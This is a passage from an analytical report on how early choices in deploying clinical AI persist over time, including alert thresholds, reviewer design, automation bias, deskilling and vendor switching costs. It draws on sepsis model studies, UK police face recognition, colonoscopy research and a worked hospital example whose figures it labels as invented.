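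The trial should vary how long hospitals wait before adding the physician. In the tipping-point model, the same remedy works after five periods and fails after six. If hospitals that added the physician after six months recovered and those that waited three years did not, a study of only one of these delays would be misleading.

In a later Music Lab experiment, Salganik and Watts tried something like a reversal. After a start-up period, they inverted the download counts, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest count. Van de Rijt reanalysed 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse song. The worse song's advantage then shrank in every pair, in both of the worlds with inverted counts. In one world, the later half of the visitors downloaded the formerly top song 75 times and the formerly bottom song 74 times. In the other, the figures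 were 99 and 58. The false counts had no lasting effect on these listeners, who could judge the songs for themselves.

### Simulation

A trial with hundreds of hospitals would take years, but a computer can repeat an imaginary hospital's history thousands of times with one detail changed. In a doctoral dissertation, Obschonka simulated organizations whose members learn from one another depending on how similar they are. The simulation tested how staff turnover, reorganization and a top management team affect an organization's escape from an entrenched path. Differences between the simulated members could survive while the path formed. If hospitals behave the same way, some nurses may keep older ways of working even after the alert has become routine, and the hospital could draw on them to change course.

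Simulations can help researchers decide what to measure, but their results depend on their assumptions. In the tipping-point model, lowering one starting value from 0.5 to 0.3 makes checking recover instead of collapse. Researchers would have to find out whether real wards have a boundary between these outcomes, and where it lies, before the model could predict which one would occur.

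## Default thresholds: do small differences grow?

The alert threshold is the easiest of Aldermere's four choices to change. If a poor threshold still does harm after someone corrects it, the cause must be what people learned or built while it was in use.

Some patients who are about to deteriorate have modest risk scores, and some who are fine have high ones, so lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also sets off more false alarms.

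### The arithmetic at Aldermere

Suppose that at Aldermere's threshold of 60, the alert catches 80% of the 20 patients who deteriorate on an average day and goes off for 15% of the 980 who do not. At the twin hospital's threshold of 65, it catches 60% and gives false alarms for 5%. All these figures are invented, including the shares of alerts that staff act on. The twin also sends its alerts to a physician, but the table omits this difference.

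| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms | 147 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 10% | 20% |
| Share of alerts staff act on (assumed) | 40% | 75% |
| Deteriorating patients helped | 6.4 | 9 |

If staff acted on every alert, 60 would be the better setting, since it flags four more patients who need help. But nurses who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may stop hurrying. This is alert fatigue, the decline in people's response as alerts, especially false ones, become more frequent. At the assumed response rates, Aldermere's staff act on about 65 alerts a day and the twin's staff act on 46, yet Aldermere's nurses help fewer patients.

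The result depends on how strong the fatigue is. A threshold of 60 flags a third more deteriorating patients than 65, so the twin helps more patients only if its staff's response rate is more than a third higher. If Aldermere's staff acted on 60% of alerts instead of 40%, they would help 9.6 patients, while the twin's staff would still help 9. The table also assumes that nurses respond equally often to real and false alerts. Experienced nurses can probably tell some of them apart at a glance, and a nurse who skips mostly false alarms does little harm.

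Ordinary rounds shrink the gap further. If nurses on these rounds notice half of the patients whom the alerts did not help, and do so in time, Aldermere reaches another 6.8 patients a day and the twin another 5.5, so the twin's lead falls from 2.6 patients a day to 1.3.

### Raising the threshold three years late

After three years, Aldermere copies the twin and moves its threshold to 65. The alert now flags 12 deteriorating patients a day, but the nurses have learned to ignore most alerts and still act on only 40%. They help 4.8 patients a day, fewer than the 6.4 they helped at the old setting. The new threshold does better only once the response rate passes 53%.

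If the response rate closes a third of the remaining gap to 75% each month, it reaches 52% after one month, when the nurses help 6.2 patients a day, and 59% after two, when they help 7.1. A manager who compared the two settings after four weeks would conclude that the change had failed. If the response rate never recovered (hysteresis), that manager would be right to go back to 60, even though 65 was the better choice on the first day.

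Nurses may be slow to notice the improvement. One alert in five is now real, up from one in ten, but a nurse who checks ten alerts still has nearly a 40% chance of finding at most one real case. Nurses who ignore most alerts also take longer to check ten. The hospital could announce the change, publish the new share of real alerts, and give the alert a different name or appearance so that nurses do not treat it like the old one.

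### The Epic sepsis model

Real hospitals went through a similar correction with Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released the first version in 2018, and an unfavourable independent evaluation came out in 2021.

Later tests of that version gave very different results from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

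In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found the threshold at each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% | Share of patients without sepsis flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
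|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Emory would have caught more than 60% with Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also have had more false alarms. Some of the difference may come from the local tuning, which can make the same score represent different risks at the two sites. Patients also differ between sites. Wong and colleagues cite Lyons and colleagues' 2023 study of nine networked hospitals as evidence that the first version's performance depended on how complex the patients were and how common sepsis was. So two hospitals that keep the same preset may start with different safety margins, before any difference has had time to grow.

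Lowering the threshold cannot help patients for whom the model has no usable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if standard blood count results are not yet back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that window, and the study excluded them. Catching 60% of the remaining cases would mean catching about 42% of all cases at Michigan, and about 54% at Emory, where only 10% were excluded this way. Faster blood tests might help Michigan more than a lower threshold would.

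The number of alerts staff receive also depends on how soon the system can repeat one. The model recalculates each score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold all day could set off 96 alerts. If the system waits eight hours before repeating an alert, the same patient sets off three. Wong and colleagues simulated this eight-hour rule and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though an alert was still unlikely to be right. A project team could debate for weeks whether to set the threshold at 60 or 65 but leave the repeat interval at the vendor's default, even though the interval might matter more to the nurses.

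### Testing a threshold before launch

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, ran the revised model for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between caught cases and false alarms by one common criterion. It flagged 82.4% of sepsis cases and 19.3% of other patients, close to the figures invented for Aldermere's threshold of 60. Staff would have had to check an average of 8.7 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, with about 250 patients flagged each day across the group.

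The count of false alarms also depends on how sepsis is defined. Among the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases under the definition most common in research but only 2,366 under the one used in US hospital quality reports. The same alert could therefore be correct under one definition and false under the other. A hospital has to choose a definition before it compares thresholds, or its managers may argue about the numbers when they disagree about what the alert is for.

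A silent test gives the clearest answer if it is run before launch. Once an alert is running, it may change when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis cases. An alert can then look more accurate partly because doctors responded to it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test the old and new versions silently side by side, but their four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that skips the silent test before launch can still change its threshold later, but it will be harder to find out what the threshold should be.

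### Changing the number or changing the model

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a more accurate model can reduce both. When each version of the sepsis model was set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. The second version did better at all four health systems.

Many customers kept the first version anyway. Dutta and colleagues report, from Epic's figures, that 125 organizations were using the first version and 78 the second in May 2025, two and a half years after the second came out. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 were using the second and more than 100 still used the first.

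These counts are only indirect evidence about default thresholds. They suggest that organizations can be slow to replace what they first installed, but changing the model takes far more work than changing a threshold. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained its copy on about 250,000 past visits. A small hospital may have had good reasons to wait, especially since all four systems in the comparison had tuned the new version and none tested it untuned. Neither study counted how many hospitals had kept a preset threshold, so the strength of the default effect (people's tendency to keep an option someone else has preset) is still unknown for hospital alerts.

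### A threshold that UK police raised and lowered again

UK police forces, by contrast, changed a face recognition threshold and then changed it back within about a month. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, and a program made by Cognitec returns the photographs that resemble it most. With a threshold in place, the program returns only photographs with a similarity score above it.

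The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a test of this program in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 photographs. In some searches the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In the rest it did not, so any match in those searches was false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all volunteers | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
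|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 raises the share of searches that find the right person by half a percentage point, but it makes false matches nearly five times as common. The gap in false match rates between Black and white women grows from about 10 percentage points at 0.80 to 57 at 0.70, while the ratio between them falls from about 100:1 to about 5:1, so critics and defenders of the lower setting could both cite true figures. At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but in searches that should succeed, the program still finds more of the Asian volunteers (98%) than of the Black volunteers (87%).

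False matches are probably more common in real use at any given threshold, because the police database is about a hundred times larger, so it contains more people who might resemble the person in the picture. The volunteers' photographs were also generally of good quality, unlike many security camera images. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

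Official documents establish only part of what happened next. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said the laboratory's first findings reached the Home Office in March 2024. Ministers heard of the bias in October 2024, and the final report arrived in April 2025. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before it commented on the report, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

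Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* is based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

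Neither the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test nor Jones's answer mentions this episode. But the police inspectorate later reviewed the threshold changes in its own report, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. That is good reason to believe the threshold did change, though the exact months and the two percentages rest on documents that the journalists saw.

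### What the police could and could not see

Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, so a fall from 56% to 14% would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. If nearly all were wrong, the higher threshold saved officers a lot of pointless checking, but if half were right, it left thousands of suspects unidentified each month.

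Officers noticed the missing leads at once. People whom a search wrongly lists as possible suspects usually do not know this, so they cannot complain. Dekker made a similar point about managers who can measure how much money a change saves but not how much it reduces safety. The police case supports the view that organizations can correct an early choice quickly, but it also shows that people correct the problems they notice, and here the correction brought the bias back.

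Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the laboratory's table, the setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. In a second answer in March 2026, Jones said that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force. That chief constable can therefore correct it everywhere, but there are no forces with different settings to compare.

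Jones also said the laboratory had tested a replacement program and found settings at which it shows no statistically significant bias. The police had not yet tried it in operation. As with the sepsis model, a better program may ease a conflict that no choice of threshold could resolve.

A false match harms someone only if the police act on it. The rules require a trained operator and an investigator to check each possible match and find other evidence before acting on it. But some less experienced investigators did not always understand this requirement, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the announcement of a report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. Some investigators may therefore act on matches too readily, whereas false alarms may lead nurses to respond too little. Wilding and Boffey report that by November 2025 forces had not recorded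 any wrongful arrests from searches of the database, though nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

### Steep effects and growing effects

According to the laboratory's figures, changing the threshold by 0.05 can multiply false matches by five. This effect is large, but it doesn't grow. It appears in full on the first day and disappears when someone restores the old threshold. The same is true of the 102 extra alerts a day that Aldermere receives with a threshold of 60. If it still receives 102 extra alerts a day after five years, the effect has persisted without growing.

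The effect grows only if people's behaviour changes while the threshold stays the same. Suppose investigators wrongly act on 1 false match in 100. Five times as many false matches then lead to only five times as many mistakes. If the extra work also makes investigators hurry, so that they wrongly act on 2 in 100, the mistakes increase tenfold. At Aldermere, the change in behaviour is a fall in the response rate, and as a result the setting that flags more patients helps fewer.

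The evidence that small differences in thresholds have large effects is much better than the evidence that those effects grow over time. Neither sepsis study measured how often staff acted on an alert, and at Mass General Brigham there were no alerts to act on. In the police case, officers' complaints reversed the change within weeks.

The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied may already have the evidence to settle whether staff who stop responding to alerts start again once the alerts improve. Each replaced a weak model with a better one without changing how the alerts reached staff. Their records should show what share of alerts led to a blood test or an antibiotic within the next hour or two. If that share rose over the months after the switch by more than the improvement in accuracy would explain, staff were regaining trust in the alerts. If it stayed flat, the old model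 was still affecting patients after the hospitals had replaced it.

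## Choice of reviewers: could the effects have been foreseen?

An alert helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, so Aldermere's managers had to decide who should receive it. When they chose the bedside nurse, they also determined how experienced the reviewer would be, how many alerts each reviewer would get in an hour, whether the nurse would examine a patient before or after seeing the AI's score, and whether the nurse could overrule it.

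At a threshold of 60, Aldermere's alert goes off 163 times a day, or nearly seven times an hour. If each check takes ten minutes, the checks take 68 minutes of work an hour, more than one dedicated reviewer could do. At the twin's threshold of 65, the 61 daily alerts take about 25 minutes an hour. Aldermere spreads the checks over all its bedside nurses, so nobody has to add up the total time.

Permission to overrule the AI may also have little effect in practice. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm but may need a physician to order the treatment for a real one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians also risk liability for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. The review supports recording the reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. If Aldermere asked for reasons only when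 staff disagreed with the AI, agreeing would be quicker than disagreeing.

### The nurses who kept Sepsis Watch going

Duke University's health system put nurses between the physicians and Sepsis Watch, an AI tool that estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis. Sendak, a member of Duke's innovation institute, describes how planning began in 2016, when the system's leaders assembled a team of statisticians, data scientists, data engineers and clinicians. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, the team wanted a workflow that would add little work for front-line staff. The team worked out the details with rapid response nurses from the cardiac intensive care unit, who began reviewing the tool's output on 5 November 2018. Choosing nurses from another unit probably spared the emergency staff another screen to watch.

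*Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, describes how the nurses then had to do more than read risk scores and pass them on. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that physicians were sometimes indifferent or suspicious when nurses phoned them with a warning. Physicians asked why the AI had flagged a patient, and the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm. It was also awkward for a nurse to tell a physician which patient to look at. PS News (2023) reports that the tool challenged the established hierarchy between the two professions.

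The nurses worked around these problems. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published the study, they used what they knew of the team's schedules and developed new routines that made the warnings more acceptable. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, the effort of mending the working relationships and flows of information that a new technology disrupts. According to a passage quoted in *Sepsis Watch in Practice* (McNealy, 2020), such work does not aim to restore the status quo.

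*AI Can Help Patients* gives the nurses much of the credit for Duke's continued use of the tool. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the tool, also reports that Duke has doubled its result on a three-hour measure of sepsis care since the launch. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the nurses' contribution from the software's. Duke did not run the same tool at another hospital with the warnings going straight to physicians, so nobody knows whether it would have failed without the nurses.

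A later manager who knew only that the nurses "review alerts" might still replace them with an automatic message to the physician. The message would contain the same score, but nobody would choose a good moment to send it or persuade a doubtful physician to come. Aldermere is already close to this, because its bedside nurses have their own patients to look after and little time to persuade physicians.

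### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

A reviewer also has to notice when the AI is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision support software.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested automation bias on 27 radiologists in 2023 (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

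| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right, so a hospital that tested reviewers only in those cases might conclude that junior staff were good enough. When the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though still less than half the time. The exact percentages may not carry over to practice, because nobody's health depended on the answers and 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers with real patients might take more care, but they would also see errors less often and might stop expecting them.

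An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but such omissions matter a great deal at Aldermere, where a nurse may take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

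Training may not be enough to prevent this. Researchers gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and let them consult a language model. For half of them, the model's advice contained serious errors in three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Rewards for accuracy may not be enough either. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 843 people answered questions with or without AI advice, and with or without something at stake. With nothing at stake, access to the advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points and the share of "I don't know" answers by 30. Raising the stakes cut the loss of accuracy to 11 points but did not make people significantly more willing to say "I don't know". This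 matters for review because a nurse who doesn't feel unsure has no reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch suggests showing how probable each AI output is and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. Sending the alert to a physician too, as Aldermere's twin does, might also help, but only if the physician and nurse reach their opinions separately. The same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. If the physician accepts the AI's score and the nurse accepts the physician's opinion, neither has checked the score independently.

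### Judging before the AI answers

A reviewer who forms an opinion first has something to compare with the AI's answer. Suppose the AI detects 70% of Aldermere's deteriorating patients and nurses working without it would also detect 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 9%, or about 2 of the 20 patients who deteriorate each day. If nurses checked only the patients the AI flagged, the hospital would miss 30%, or 6 patients. The real number would fall between these, because some patients are hard for both to spot.

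*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which trainee teachers who wrote down their own plan before seeing the AI's were less easily misled. The paper also raises the possibility that people who have committed to an answer will keep it even when the AI offers a better one. The experiment didn't measure which mental processes produced the effect, so it gives limited guidance on how nurses would respond.

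The AI's opinion must be independent too. In the randomized trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians consulted an AI either before or after making their own diagnoses. The researchers checked 58 of the cases and found that the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not seen them and 48% of the time when it had. The AI seems to have repeated much of what it read, yet 97% of the clinicians who consulted it after making their own diagnoses agreed that its recommendations increased their confidence. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion may therefore need to withhold the clinician's diagnoses from the AI.

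Nurses at Aldermere can already judge a patient's condition before seeing the AI's score, because they see patients on their ordinary rounds whether or not the alert has gone off. If the managers cut those rounds, nurses would more often first learn of a patient's problem from the score, even though no one had decided that the AI's judgement should come first.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

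Reviewers who rely on an AI for long enough might become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) measured how often doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

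In late 2021, the centres installed an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which was then active on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations without AI in the three months before installation with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years.

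The drop may have had other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly reflect an unusually good period before the centres introduced AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

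A secondary result of the study strengthens this doubt. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% from before installation. If the doctors had lost skill but the patients were the same, the AI should have made up at least some of the loss, and perhaps it did. But a change in the kind of patients would also have lowered the rate, whether the AI was on or off. The study does not show how much lost skill and a change in patients each contributed.

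Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after the AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
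|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after removal than before. This kind of reversal test could reveal hysteresis, and it found none. But the result for experienced doctors is also statistically compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

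The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may simply have improved over the three years.

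After AI was installed, the doctors in the Polish study still did nearly half of the study's examinations without it. If the loss of skill was real, regular practice without the tool did not prevent it. Aldermere might therefore preserve more skill by keeping some nurses permanently on a ward without the alert than by rotating nurses through it.

### More work than people can review

Software companies keep better records of review than hospitals do, because programmers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

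By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
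| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

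The cause seems to have been the volume of work more than leniency towards AI. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive human review as the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public code from 224 organizations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Reviewing AI code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

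Reviewers may not direct their limited time to the riskiest changes. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found that the shares of pull requests that the company merged into its products and later reverted, or undid, stayed about the same. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence of how many errors reviewers caught. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes once contained a serious defect and reviewers caught 6, so 4 got through. Later, AI writes code with only 5 defects per 100 changes, but reviewers catch just 1, so 4 still get through. The company reverts as many changes per 100 as before, although the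 share of defects that reviewers catch has fallen from 60% to 20%. If a future tool brought the number of defects back to 10 and reviewers still caught 20%, 8 would get through.

Counting reverts also misses defects nobody has found yet and code that works today but is hard to maintain. An approval without comment could follow ten minutes of careful reading or a single click. The company could measure its safety margin more directly by planting known errors in a sample of changes, counting how many of the errors reviewers catch, and removing the rest before release.

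### What managers could have known

The company could have predicted the extra load, since doubling each engineer's output without doubling the number of reviewers was bound to give each reviewer more work. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. The company could have done both in June 2025. The thinner review would look like an avoidable error if it turns out to have let through costly defects, but otherwise it may have been a reasonable trade-off.

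Managers also had warning of automation bias and skill loss. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy cautioned about deskilling in 2019, two years before the Polish centres installed their AI. Yet Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise. The society had identified a risk, but nobody had measured how likely or how large the loss would be, and the evidence still conflicts. Nobody has shown how to prevent the loss, so it would be unfair to call it an avoidable error. But a hospital can cheaply record how well its staff perform without AI before installation and at intervals afterwards, so one that ignores a published warning and never checks has less excuse.

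Experts identified the danger in advance, and in the experiments on wrong advice the harm appeared within a single session, so none of this resembles a small difference growing until no one could predict its effects.

Sepsis Watch fits Dekker's account better. The team spent two years preparing, included clinicians, and consulted the nurses before launch, but much of the nurses' work emerged only once the tool was in use. Somebody might have guessed that physicians would resist being called by a nurse on an algorithm's behalf. It would have been much harder to guess which routines would win the physicians over, or that the tool's survival might depend on those routines. A manager could still find out by asking the nurses after a month what they do besides reading the scores, and could then write the answer into the job description. Duke's team could hardly have foreseen that the nurses would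 need time for this work, but other hospitals can now learn from Duke's experience, and it would be a mistake for them to install a similar tool without allowing that time.

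## Vendor selection: what holds the choice in place?

The nurses at Duke learned to work with one particular tool, Sepsis Watch. If Duke replaced it, the nurses would keep their standing with the physicians but would have to learn how far to trust a new score. That relearning is part of the switching cost, which is everything an organization must spend, redo or risk to replace a system or supplier.

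Aldermere's managers chose the alert that came with the record system because it needed no new contract or connection. Replacing it with another company's product would require both, among other things.

| Part of the cost | What Aldermere would have to do | What could happen to the safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Pay any exit fee and negotiate with a new vendor | Nothing, unless the new terms let the vendor withdraw at short notice |
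| Data formats | Convert vital signs and test results for the new product | A wrong unit or missing field produces wrong scores |
| Prompts and integrations | Rewrite the instructions behind the AI summaries and reconnect them to the chart | Old instructions may produce worse summaries |
| Safety testing | Run the new alert silently and choose a threshold | Without a test, errors come to light only on the wards |
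| Staff habits | Retrain the nurses | Nurses may miss errors they would have caught in the old product |

Apart from the exit fee, switching vendors is mostly work that a hospital could do badly to save money. The savings would show up in this year's accounts, but the resulting errors might not appear for months.

Aldermere's summaries come from a language model that follows written instructions, called prompts. People adjust prompts until the output looks right, and wording that suits one model may not suit another. State of AI quotes a chief information officer, surveyed in 2025 by the investment firm a16z, whose company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models and found that changing models could take a lot of engineering. Spending a week rewriting prompts is an expense, but a more serious risk is that the new model responds differently to an old instruction and omits an allergy from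 a summary, which could harm someone.

Many firms seem to worry about data formats. The consultancy BCG found that 77% preferred to keep their own way of organizing data rather than adopt a platform's. A former vendor executive told BCG that a customer who uses a supplier's login system also becomes tied to its collaboration tools.

Testing takes longer at small hospitals. With 20 deteriorating patients a day, Aldermere could run a new alert silently for a month and collect 600 cases. If the alert caught 80% of them, the true figure would probably be within about 3 percentage points of that. A hospital with 50 inpatients and the same 2% rate has one deteriorating patient a day. After a month, its margin of error would be about 14 points, and it would need 20 months to match Aldermere's precision.

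A better product can be more dangerous for a while because staff are used to the old one. Suppose the old alert misses 6 of the 20 patients each day. The nurses know what kind of patient it tends to miss, so they notice 5 of the 6. The new alert misses only 4, but they are different patients, and at first the nurses notice 2. That leaves two patients a day unnoticed instead of one. The new alert is safer only once the nurses notice more than three-quarters of the patients it misses.

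Cutting the cost of switching vendors therefore doesn't always make switching safer. A common data format saves a hospital money and removes a source of error, but skipping the silent test saves money by shifting risk to patients.

### Why hospitals use their record vendor's models

Richwine and colleagues found that most hospitals that use predictive AI have models from their record vendor, and convenience probably explains much of this. *Bending the patient safety curve* describes how Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals because it came with Epic's record system. Researchers had published more than 1,800 studies of AI programs for predicting sepsis, but hospitals had not widely adopted any of those programs.

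This kind of bundling is not self-reinforcing, because a hospital that takes the bundled model avoids a new contract and connection whether or not other hospitals do the same. The advantage can therefore be as large on the first day as in the tenth year.

Lack of information may also keep the vendor's model in place. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, 61% of US hospitals with predictive models check their accuracy on local data and 44% check for bias. Well-resourced health systems check more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* put the accuracy figure about ten percentage points higher, but the two studies may have counted differently.

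Even the higher figure may include hospitals that haven't tested every model. In the national survey described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a hospital counts as checking accuracy if it has tested most or all of its predictive AI. A hospital with ten models could test all but the alert on its wards and still count. The survey also covers checks for bias and monitoring after installation, but none of these checks compares a model with a competitor's.

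A hospital could therefore pass every check without learning that another product would catch more of its patients. The correction that Liebowitz and Margolis expect cannot begin until the hospital learns this. If Aldermere's managers have never compared products, they might keep the alert even if switching were free.

### What business leaders expect and what they report

*Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey of 542 American executives and other decision-makers whose organizations pay for AI. Its publisher, Zapier, sells software that connects programs and lets customers swap AI models, so the company benefits if readers worry about lock-in.

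Of these leaders, 89% thought they could change AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Of the 66% who had already tried to move between AI platforms, 42% reported a smooth transition. For the other 58%, the move either failed or took significantly more effort than they had expected.

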